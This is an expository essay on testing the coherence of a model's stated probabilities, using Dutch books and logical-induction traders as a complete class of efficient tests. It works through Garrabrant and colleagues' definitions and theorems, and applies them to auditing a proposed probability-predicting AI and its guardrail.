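# Logical-induction traders as an exhaustive class of coherence tests for learned world models

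## Probabilities as prices, and the problem of choosing which questions to ask

A coherence test compares stated probabilities with one another rather than with the facts. If a weather service puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 percent and the chance of no rain at 50 percent, we can tell today that at least one of the numbers is wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied this kind of mistake to betting: a person with such beliefs regards as fair a set of bets that together lose money whether or not it rains. Their idea became one of the standard arguments for the laws of probability, and it now has a second use. Many computer models trained on large bodies of text will give a probability for almost any claim in ordinary language, and a tester can look for losing bets among those probabilities without knowing which claims are true. But such a model can answer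 far more questions than anyone could ask, so the mistakes a tester finds depend on which questions the tester chooses.

### A probability as the price of a share

A probability can be read as a price. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.6, then 0.6 is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a share that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A buyer at that price gains 0.4 if the claim is true and loses 0.6 if it is false. By that person's own estimate, the buyer's expected gain (0.6 × 0.4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 0.6), so they have no reason to prefer either side of the bet. A tester can also treat a model's elicited probability, the number it outputs when asked how likely a claim is, as the price of a share in that claim, even though the model has no money to lose.

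Now suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a claim and, in answer to a separate question, 0.5 to its negation. A bettor sells the model one share in each and collects 1.10. Exactly one share will pay, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.10.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Price received for the share in the claim | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Price received for the share in its negation | +0.50 | +0.50 |
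| Payment on the share in the claim | −1.00 | 0 |
| Payment on the share in its negation | 0 | −1.00 |
| Bettor's gain | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Neither bet is bad at the model's own prices, but the model loses by holding both. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the stated probabilities, that earns the bettor a profit in every possible world. A "world" here is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to all the claims in question. If the two prices had added up to 0.90, the bettor would have bought both shares and gained the same amount.

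Other logical relations between claims allow other Dutch books. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster that gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election. A bettor who sells it a share in each collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1. Similarly, a model might put "the bill passes by a wide margin" at 0.5 and "the bill passes" at 0.3. The bettor sells the first share, buys the second and keeps the difference of 0.2. If the first share pays, so does the second, and the two payments cancel. In both cases the bettor only needs to know how the claims are logically related, not which of them is true.

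De Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they leave no opening for a Dutch book. His theorem says that they are coherent exactly when at least one probability distribution over the possible worlds reproduces all the stated numbers. If some distribution does reproduce the prices, then under that distribution every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero, and so does every combination of bets, so no combination can be profitable in every world. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half of the theorem to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.) The other half can be pictured geometrically. Each world is a point, with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one. The coherent price lists are the mixtures of these points, and together they fill a solid region with flat sides. A price list outside the region lies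 beyond one of those sides, and the bettor can work out from the tilt of that side how many shares to buy or sell in each claim.

Coherence defined this way is all or nothing, which is too crude for a real model. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster's answers are never perfectly consistent from one run to the next, and that an election model shouldn't be rejected because it gives a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on another. A better, graded measure is the guaranteed profit, the most a bettor can be sure of winning per unit staked. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, and it grows as they move further from any possible distribution.

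Philosophers have long disputed how much the prospect of a sure loss proves about a person's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can decline to bet, and that a bookie could reverse the bets and hand over a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses that symmetry to build a mirror-image "Czech Book" argument, which leads to the absurd conclusion that people ought to violate the laws of probability. These objections matter less to an auditor, who does not collect on the bets. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the bet shows that a contradiction exists and how large it is. Coherence is therefore a weak virtue, since a model that assigns 0.99 to "the Moon is made of cheese" and 0.01 to its negation is coherent.

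### Why a limited reasoner cannot be fully coherent

The consequences of de Finetti's theorem depend on which worlds count as possible. If they are the worlds that logic permits, a share in a mathematical theorem pays 1 in all of them. Anyone who prices the theorem at 0.7 is open to a Dutch book with a single bet, because a trader can buy the share from them, wait for the proof and keep 0.3. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

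*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the oddity with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Under the laws of probability, a statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies. So if the digit is a 7, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation.

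The same work separates two kinds of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory treats as one. Both can arise when an observer tries to predict the output of a computer running a known program. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only observation can remove it. If the observer knows the input but the program computes a remote digit of π, the uncertainty is logical, and thinking for longer removes it. Probability theory explains well how to learn from seeing the coin but not how to learn from thinking, because it assumes an ideal reasoner who has already done all the thinking.

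Even as an ideal that no one can reach, the ordinary standard of coherence gives bad guidance to reasoners who fall short of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookie can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who must post odds on a sentence that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, while a guess of 0 or 1 might happen to be right, even if her evidence supports something in the middle. An auditor who applied this standard to a model's mathematical beliefs would therefore reward the model for rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1. Faster computers would not remove the problem, because no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

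Garrabrant and colleagues cite several attempts to weaken the standard. In the earliest, from 1950, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a form of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, which is a waste if the computing costs more than the prize.

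A common repair is to enforce the rule about implications only once somebody has proved the implication. This removes the absurdity about 1 + 1 = 2, but it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives, and a reasoner can do very badly in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that will print a single number. A reasoner might be fully confident that the number is 0 and also fully confident that it is 1, and correct itself only when the program finishes, even though anyone can see without running the program that both cannot be right. A sensible standard therefore lies somewhere between the two extremes, allowing a reasoner to be ignorant of the number but not to contradict itself about it. It is hard to say in general which failures such a standard should allow.

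### A network that answers with probabilities

The question has become practical because engineers now propose to rely on networks that output only probabilities. One example is the Predictor at the center of Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the Predictor takes a statement in natural language and outputs the probability that it is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" the illustrative answer is 0.05. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, lists weightier questions that such a system might take, including whether a drug will treat a lung disease and whether running a piece of code will create a security risk. It describes the work as under way.

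*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) writes the Predictor's answer as Q(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x. Training aims Q at a Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by starting with a broad prior over explanations of the world and updating it on a fixed body of data. That target is a single distribution, so its answers are coherent across claims built from one another with "not", "and" and "or", though the trained network's answers may not be. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution. One reason is that, by design, each answer depends only on the current query, with no memory of earlier ones, so no step in the computation compares the answer about rain with the answer about a dry day. Because the target is coherent, an auditor who finds a Dutch book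 among such claims has proved that the Predictor missed its target on at least one of them, even if nobody can compute the target.

An auditor often cannot compare the answers with the truth. Some statements are about the distant future. Others are about things no one can observe directly, such as a person's intentions or beliefs, and Bengio and colleagues class these statements as unobservable. The training data reflect the same difficulty. They include direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as facts. They include nearly everything else only as a record that a particular source made a statement, and whether that statement is true remains a hidden variable for the Predictor to estimate.

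Some of the unverifiable answers would affect what the system releases. In LawZero's plan, the Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the release would add to the risk of harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30 percent, and the system declines to answer. Nobody could safely test the 30 percent estimate by experiment, but an auditor can still ask the Predictor linked questions. If it gives "this release leads to a death" a higher probability than "this release leads to a death or a serious injury", at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and a guardrail that used only the second might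 let the answer through.

Bengio and colleagues recommend stress tests of this kind, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments. Researchers who study today's language models use the same approach for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues adopted it because a forecast about 2028 cannot be checked until 2028. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed Dutch books against language models from their forecasts, and stress that the method needs no record of outcomes.

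### What a list of checks can miss

In practice, an auditor picks query sets, which are groups of logically linked claims, and checks the elicited probabilities in each group together. Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. For instance, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, two paraphrases should get the same probability, and a consequence should be at least as probable as whatever implies it. A forecaster that fails any of these checks badly has contradicted itself, but one that passes all ten may still be incoherent.

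Suppose, for example, that three candidates stand for an office that only one person can hold, and a model gives each a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of not winning. Each candidate's two probabilities sum to 1, and any two candidates' chances of winning sum to 0.8, which is possible for two people who cannot both win. An auditor who checks claims singly and in pairs will find no inconsistency, yet a bettor who sells one share in each candidate at the model's prices collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1. The auditor can add a check for three-way contests, but there are also four-way contests, chains of implication and conditional claims, and the number of possible query sets soon becomes too large for any person or machine to work through.

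Training on the list makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues built a program that corrects a forecaster by asking it related questions and trading its answers off against one another. The corrected forecaster did better on the checks the program optimized for, but it did no better on held-out checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. This was one method applied to the models of 2024, and a better method might generalize. Still, the result is direct evidence that a forecaster can do well on a fixed list of checks and be incoherent just outside it.

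*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes replacing the list of checks with an adversary that searches for violations, and it sorts possible bettors into a ladder of classes. Searching removes the need to write down every check in advance, but the underlying problem remains because an adversary can find only the bets that its class allows. The important property is therefore the coverage of the class, meaning the set of failures that at least one test in it would detect.

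A class of tests that caught every failure of logic would have to include testers who knew every theorem, which would only shift the demand for omniscience from the reasoner to the tester. A more modest goal is a class of tests that misses nothing an efficient tester could find, where "efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some polynomial. Such a class would also settle which failures a limited reasoner may be excused. Logical induction offers a candidate. Garrabrant and colleagues count a sequence of prices as reasonable if no trader can make unlimited profit from it at limited risk, where a trader is a betting strategy that a polynomial-time program can write out day by day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarize the reasoning in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*: if the prices never come to reflect some pattern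 that an efficient method can identify, a clever trader can use that pattern to exploit them.

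## What a trader is, and when it exploits a set of beliefs

De Finetti's bettor bets once, against one list of prices, and already knows how the claims are logically related. In logical induction, bettors bet every day, while prices change and proofs are still arriving. The definitions below describe the prices, proofs and bettors separately, then combine them into a condition on the prices.

### Prices, proofs and the worlds that remain

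A pricing is a computable rule that gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n. Even a single reasoner that writes down probabilities day after day counts as a market. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time.

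The reasoner has to write its beliefs down because what it knows differs from what it could work out. Most people can see at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but with fourteen ones they have to stop and count. Only what is in column n counts as the reasoner's belief on day n, even if it could easily have done better with another hour.

The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. Dₙ is the set of all sentences published by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The framework is not limited to mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image, with a process that publishes facts about those bits over time.

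A "world" is again an assignment of true or false to every sentence, but the consistency requirement is weaker than the one de Finetti's theorem needs. On day n, a world has to follow the logical rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and it has to make everything in Dₙ true. It doesn't have to agree with the rest of arithmetic. Until the process publishes "1+1=2", some worlds make that sentence false, although no world makes both a sentence and its negation true. The requirement is weaker because a program can check any finite part of a world against Dₙ, but no program can decide in general whether a world agrees with all of arithmetic. As the process publishes more, fewer worlds remain, and each day we judge a bettor's performance by the worlds that remain.

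### A strategy is a formula for placing orders

A trading strategy for day n is a list of orders, and the size of each order may depend on the prices. If the strategy buys s₁ shares of φ₁ at price p₁, s₂ shares of φ₂ at price p₂, and so on, it has the form

T = s₁ × (φ₁ − p₁) + s₂ × (φ₂ − p₂) + … + sₖ × (φₖ − pₖ)

Each φ in the formula is the share's eventual value, 1 or 0, so each bracket is the gain on one share bought at the current price. A negative s means that the strategy sells. If we replace each φ with the share's current price, every bracket becomes zero, so no order gains or loses anything when shares are valued at market prices. A strategy can gain only in worlds where the shares' values differ from their prices.

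Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with three orders. The strategy buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 0.90, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 0.05, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 0.98. The net cost is 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47. What the strategy has gained or lost depends on the world:

| | Goldbach's conjecture true | Goldbach's conjecture false |
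|---|---|---|
| "1+1=2" true | +0.53 | +1.53 |
| "1+1=2" false | −6.47 | −5.47 |

At the start, all four worlds are still possible, so the strategy could be down by as much as 6.47. When the deductive process publishes "1+1=2", that rules out the worlds in the bottom row, and the strategy is ahead by at least 0.53, even if Goldbach's conjecture is still unsettled.

The most instructive strategy in the 2016 paper involves a sentence φ and its double negation, "it is not the case that φ is not true". Let p be the price of φ on day 5 and q the price of the double negation. The strategy is

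(q − p) × (φ − p) + (p − q) × (¬¬φ − q)

Suppose p is 0.40 and q is 0.55. The strategy buys 0.15 shares of φ for 0.06 and sells 0.15 shares of the double negation for 0.0825. Shares of the two sentences pay the same amount in every world, so the payments cancel and the strategy keeps 0.0225, the square of the price gap. If the double negation is cheaper, the strategy buys it and sells φ instead. If the prices are equal, it does not trade.

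This strategy would work as well if φ were an unsolved problem or a sentence that its programmer could not read. The usual methods for combining experts require every expert to make predictions, and give more weight to the accurate ones. A trader can contribute without predicting anything, because it sees the combined prices and only needs to find a fault in them.

A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, and so on, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if one program, given the number n, writes out Tₙ in a time bounded by some polynomial in n. The time allowed can therefore grow each day, but not exponentially. The program writes Tₙ as a formula, and the market's prices are filled in when the formula is evaluated. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely for convenience. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give weaker traders, and a less intelligent reasoner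 could avoid being exploited by them.

### Why orders must vary smoothly with the prices

The formula for the number of shares can use any price up to and including today's. It can combine these prices with rational constants by adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two numbers, and it can divide by any quantity that can't get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a trader can buy max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) shares, which is 0.3 shares if the two prices are 0.5 and 0.2. Every such formula is continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. A trader therefore cannot follow the rule "buy one share if the price is below 0.5, and otherwise sell one".

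Without the ban, every market would fail the test, so the test could not distinguish good prices from bad ones. A formal language that can describe computer programs can describe the program that sets the prices, so it can express the sentence "My price today is below 0.5". If the market prices this sentence at 0.3, the sentence is true and a share is worth 1. If the market prices it at 0.6, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader with the abrupt rule gains at least 0.5 at any price, and with a new sentence of this kind every day it would beat every possible market.

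A trader that uses a gradual rule instead of the abrupt one buys 10 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold. It buys a whole share at 0.3 and half a share at 0.45, and it sells half a share at 0.55. At exactly 0.5 it does not trade, so the market can avoid the loss by setting that price. The same is true of any continuous rule that buys at some prices and sells at others, because it must do neither at some price in between.

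With many sentences, the argument needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology. The theorem applies to a procedure that raises the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each sentence it wants to sell, by the number of shares in the order, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that this procedure leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so neither kind of order can make money in any world. The guarantee depends on the limits on prices, and *Market Logic I*, a later post about markets of this type, bounds prices for the same reason.

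Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a market meets their criterion and is given one such sentence for each day, its prices for these sentences approach 0.5, or 0.8 if the threshold in the sentences is 0.8. They compare the market to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, the person will assign less than 80 percent probability to this very claim. Being confident either way would make the person wrong, so they do best to end up so near 80 percent that they cannot tell whether the scanner will read above or below it.

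Continuity amounts to giving the trader only finite precision in reading prices, so its bets can't jump in response to an arbitrarily small change in price. This rules out a test with a sharp threshold, such as one that bets a fixed amount whenever two paraphrases differ in price by more than 0.05. A permitted version bets nothing up to a gap of 0.05, increases the stake steadily as the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.06, and bets the full amount beyond that. It bets less than the sharp version on gaps between 0.05 and 0.06, but the tester can make that range as narrow as they like, as long as it has some width.

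This is a small drawback, and with language models it may not be one at all, since a sharp pass mark would give verdicts that flip with the noise in their answers. However, an auditor who asks a finished model about rainfall doesn't face the paradox, because the model's answer doesn't affect the weather. The paradox returns if the auditor asks the model about its own answers, or about events that its answers will influence.

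### When a trader exploits the prices

To decide whether a trader has beaten the market, add up all its strategies from day 1 to day n, evaluated at the actual prices, and work out what the total is worth in each remaining world. Do this for every day. The result is a set of numbers:

{ worth of T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ in world W, for every day n and every world W that remains on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A lower bound means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount, say 50, on any day in any remaining world. No upper bound means that for any sum, there is a day on which the trader has gained more than that in at least one remaining world. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

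The simplest case is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 0.50 forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 100. In the worst world remaining on day 99, all the shares are worthless and the trader has lost 49.50. From day 100 onwards, every share is worth 1 in every remaining world, so the trader is 50 ahead and gains another 0.50 each day. Its losses never exceeded 49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. If the proof had taken a million days, the limit on losses would have been about half a million, and the trader would still have exploited the market.

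A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Let φ and ψ be two such sentences, and suppose the axioms prove that at least one of them is true. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 0.20 and 10 shares of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. At first, both sentences are false in some remaining world, where the trader has lost the full 5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", no such world remains. In every world that is left, at least 10 of the shares pay, so the portfolio is worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase forever. No share ever has to pay out, because the definition of exploitation depends on the value of the whole portfolio in each remaining world, not on whether each sentence is settled.

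The lower bound excludes traders that win only by taking ever larger risks. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It profits on every batch but risks more on each one, so no fixed limit covers its possible losses. They also give a procedure that imposes a budget on any trader. If an order could push the trader's losses past its budget in some remaining world, the procedure shrinks the order until it can't. A trader that would never have come near its budget trades as before.

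### How exploitation differs from a Dutch book

Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books, because it allows any finite loss. A reasoner fails de Finetti's standard if it is open to a single Dutch book, but a logical inductor may lose to a trader on many days, provided the trader's total gains stay bounded. Eells's bookie, for example, wins by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. He collects for a while, but the price of that fact moves towards 1, and if it moves fast enough his gains level off. Because any finite loss is allowed, no finite stretch of prices can violate the criterion.

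How fast the errors must shrink depends on the traders. Suppose the gap between the prices of φ and its double negation is 1/n on day n, so there is a Dutch book every day. The strategy described earlier earns the square of the gap, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so that trader does not exploit the market. A second trader places the same orders multiplied by n. It earns 1/n on day n, and its total earnings grow without limit, so it exploits the market and the market fails.

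The criterion also allows bets time to settle. A Dutch book must guarantee a profit in every world considered possible when the bettor makes it, whereas a trader can carry a paper loss for years while it waits for a proof. But unsettled bets tie up its budget. If a trader bets on a new theorem every day and the proofs take longer and longer to appear, the amount at risk will soon exceed any fixed limit, so it has to hold back new bets until the old ones have settled.

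Because bets can settle late, a trader can profit from true patterns that the market misses as well as from contradictions. Let the sentence for day n be the theorem that a sum of 2n ones is even. Suppose the market prices each sentence and its negation at 0.5 until the proof appears. Until then, the sentence is true in some remaining worlds and false in others, so a tester who looks for a sure profit across those worlds finds nothing wrong. A trader that uses the pattern can still profit. It buys one share, waits for the proof, makes 0.5 and then buys a share of the current day's sentence. It never has more than 0.5 at risk, and its profits grow without limit. The criterion therefore allows the market to misprice any particular theorem, but not to keep missing a pattern that an efficient program can identify. Older repairs to coherence could not define this middle ground.

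The criterion is stricter than the rule against Dutch books in one respect, because the trader's gains need only be unlimited in some of the remaining worlds, not in all of them. For example, if a market forever prices at 0 a sentence that the process will never prove or refute, a trader can pick up one free share a day. It can't lose, and its holdings grow by 1 every day in the worlds where the sentence is true, so it exploits the market. Yet the price of 0 may be coherent, since a probability distribution can put no weight on those worlds. The market's error is to give no probability to something that has not been ruled out. An auditor who adopts the definition therefore can't assume that exploitation reveals a contradiction, or that the trader profits in the actual world.

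### Reading a trader as a test

Each part of the definition has a counterpart in an audit of a model that states probabilities.

| In logical induction | In an audit |
|---|---|
| Price of a sentence | Elicited probability |
| Deductive process | Settlement: whatever decides what bets pay, or which combinations of outcomes are possible |
| Trader | Test |
| Trader's profit | Test statistic |
| Limit on losses | Control on false alarms |
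| Set of permitted traders | Class of tests, with its coverage |

A statistical test computes a number from the data and treats a large value as evidence against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the prices are as good as they should be, and the number is the trader's profit. Profit puts very different faults on the same scale, such as different prices for paraphrases of the same claim, prices for mutually exclusive claims that sum to more than 1, and prices that ignore a pattern in arithmetic.

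Limiting a trader's losses also limits false alarms, as bets on a fair coin show. Suppose a market correctly prices heads at 0.5 on every toss. A gambler who doubles the stake after each loss recovers all losses with the first win, and with unlimited credit will eventually pass any profit target. If profit alone counted as evidence of mispricing, this gambler's profit would count against correct prices. Suppose instead that the gambler starts with 1 and can't borrow. At correct prices, the gambler's expected fortune stays at 1 however they bet, even if they plan to stop on reaching 20. The fortune can't fall below zero, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Turning 1 into 20 under these rules is therefore evidence against the prices.

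The criterion itself involves no chances of this kind, because the truth of a theorem is not random. It limits the trader's losses in the worst world not yet ruled out, and it requires unlimited profit rather than a twentyfold gain. An auditor who can ask only finitely many questions has to choose a finite multiple, and that choice also sets the rate of false alarms.

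## In what sense the traders cover every efficient test

The logical induction criterion forbids only exploitation by an efficiently computable trader. It has no separate rules for negations, elections or the digits of π. How much it achieves therefore depends on whether some permitted trader can profit from each lasting fault in the prices that a tester might care about. Garrabrant and colleagues approach this question by proof, one fault at a time. They collected seventeen demands that earlier writers had made of a good reasoner and built two of them into the criterion: a program must be able to compute the prices, and no efficient trader may exploit them. Ten more follow from the criterion.

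Each proof assumes that the prices have a fault that never goes away, then describes a trader that a polynomial-time program can write out and that makes unlimited profit from the fault at limited risk. No such trader exists for a logical inductor, so its prices can't have the fault. An auditor can read each proof as describing a test that detects a particular failure. Most of the sketches below use abrupt rules such as "sell if the sum is above 1.05", which the full proofs replace with gradual ones.

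### Prices that settle down

The convergence theorem guarantees that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. Suppose some price keeps swinging, below 0.4 on infinitely many days and above 0.6 on infinitely many others. A trader can profit by buying when the price is low and selling when it is high, whether or not the sentence is true. To keep its orders continuous, it starts buying when the price falls to 0.45 and starts selling when it rises to 0.55, always holding between zero and one share. Each round trip earns at least 0.1, so its gains have no limit, and it is never down by more than 0.5. A check of a single day's prices could miss this fault, because the prices might be coherent every day.

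Together, the limits also form a probability distribution over the worlds that agree with all the axioms, so they fully meet de Finetti's standard of coherence, including certainty about every theorem. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this: provable sentences have price 1, refutable sentences have price 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" equals the sum of their prices.

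Suppose the prices of two such sentences settle at 0.3 each, but the price of "one or the other" settles at 0.7. A trader waits until the prices have almost stopped moving and the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which both sentences are true. Each day from then on, it sells one share of "one or the other" and buys one share of each sentence. The payouts cancel in every remaining world, and the trader keeps about 0.1 a day.

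This trader must start on the right day, which is hardcoded in its program. The class contains a version of the trader for every possible starting day, so one of them is right, but the proof doesn't show which. An auditor who relies on this kind of coverage knows that a profitable trader exists but still has to find it.

Another theorem shows that the prices of sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute must converge to values strictly between 0 and 1. If a market priced such a sentence at 0 forever, traders could get shares for free. They could also exploit a price that only sank towards 0. A trader with 1 to spend could buy a share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The total cost would never exceed 1, but the number of shares would grow without limit.

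### Patterns that show before their proofs arrive

A program can easily price every theorem correctly in the limit by starting every sentence at 0 and raising it to 1 when its proof appears. Giving theorems high prices before their proofs appear is much harder.

The provability induction theorem applies to any list of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a polynomial-time program can write out. For such a list, Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. For any particular input, "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is provable by running the program to the end. Even if the run for input n lasts until long after day n, the price of the sentence about input n is close to 1 by day n, for all large enough n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market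 to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

The trader behind this result buys an underpriced share, waits for the proof, collects the payout and buys again. It has to detect when a share has paid off, and working that out from the published sentences may take longer than its time limit allows. So it runs a limited number of steps of the check each day and treats the share as unsettled until the check finishes. The delay postpones its next purchase but costs it no money.

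The prices must also meet deadlines earlier than day n. If a program can list the theorems, other programs can list the even-numbered and odd-numbered ones separately, so the prices must keep up with two new theorems a day. Splitting the list into ten parts shows that they must also keep up with ten a day.

### Logical relations between claims

Many claims that matter to an auditor come in groups whose members constrain one another. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out a new group of k claims each day, and the axioms prove that exactly one claim in each group is true. Then the sum of the k prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For the slow program, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must therefore add up to nearly 1, even if nobody can say which claim is right.

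If the sum of the prices kept rising above 1.05, a trader could sell one share of each claim, wait until exactly one of them is true in every remaining world, and keep at least 0.05. If the sum kept falling below 0.95, the trader would buy instead. Checks on single claims and pairs can't detect a market that keeps pricing three rival candidates at 0.4 each, but the trader for k = 3 would profit from it. The class contains a trader for every k, so nobody has to add a check for four-way contests.

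The most general result of this kind is affine coherence. For each day n, let a polynomial-time program write out a weighted sum of claims,

Aₙ = c + a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₖφₖ

The weights in the sum Aₙ may be negative and may depend continuously on the prices, as long as their total size stays within a fixed bound. If Aₙ is at least b in every world that agrees with the axioms, then any shortfall of its day-n price below b shrinks to zero as n grows. When φ implies ψ, the sum is ψ − φ and b is 0, so the price of ψ must be at least the price of φ, up to an error that shrinks to zero. For seven claims of which exactly three are true, the prices must add up to nearly 3, even while news about individual claims moves their prices.

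Linear inequalities account for every kind of incoherence in a finite query set, because each flat side of the region of coherent price lists corresponds to one inequality, and an incoherent list violates at least one of them. Affine coherence covers an inequality if an efficient program can list it and others like it, one for each day, without having to prove them.

The proof has to account for money tied up in unsettled bets. Suppose that on every day n a trader spends 1 on a combination that it can sell for 2, but only on day 4n. Every purchase doubles its money, but by day 1,000 the trader has spent 1,000 and taken in only 500. Its debt keeps growing without limit, so it does not exploit the market.

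Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a lemma about return on investment. They assign a small trader to each day's opportunity, and let one large trader copy all the small ones at reduced size. The large trader tracks the positions that are not yet sure to make a profit, and scales down each new position so that the total at risk never exceeds 1. Once a position's profit is guaranteed, the large trader can use the money for new positions. The lemma applies if every small trader is sure to earn at least some fixed fraction of the number of shares it trades, and if the large trader can compute that number in advance. Opportunities of this kind must then shrink to nothing, because otherwise the large trader would exploit the market.

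The lemma makes it easier to extend the coverage to a new consistency check. Someone proposing the check only has to show that each failure allows a bet with a guaranteed return above some fixed rate, and that an efficient program can write out the bets. They do not have to design a long-run strategy.

### Frequencies, when the truth is out of reach

So far, the traders have relied on proofs or logical relations. Other faults show up only in statistics. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to many claims and only half of them are true, it is miscalibrated, even if no two of its answers conflict.

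Garrabrant and colleagues measure such faults as follows. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently listed sequence of sentences that the axioms can decide, and let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. A selection rule gives each sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices, and the weights must add up to infinity. The bias up to day n is the weighted average error:

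[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The recurring unbiasedness theorem guarantees that this bias comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, so if it converges, it converges to zero. A rule that selects the days on which the price is near 0.8 tests calibration, because about 80 percent of the selected claims should be true. Calibration alone is easy to fake, since a forecaster can raise the success rate of its 80 percent forecasts by assigning 80 percent to claims it knows are true. The theorem is harder to satisfy this way because it applies to every selection rule an efficient trader can use, including rules that pick out those claims.

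If the prices of the selected claims stayed too low on average by some fixed margin, a series of small traders could each buy a run of these claims. Each run has a guaranteed return, even though any single purchase could lose money, so the return-on-investment lemma applies.

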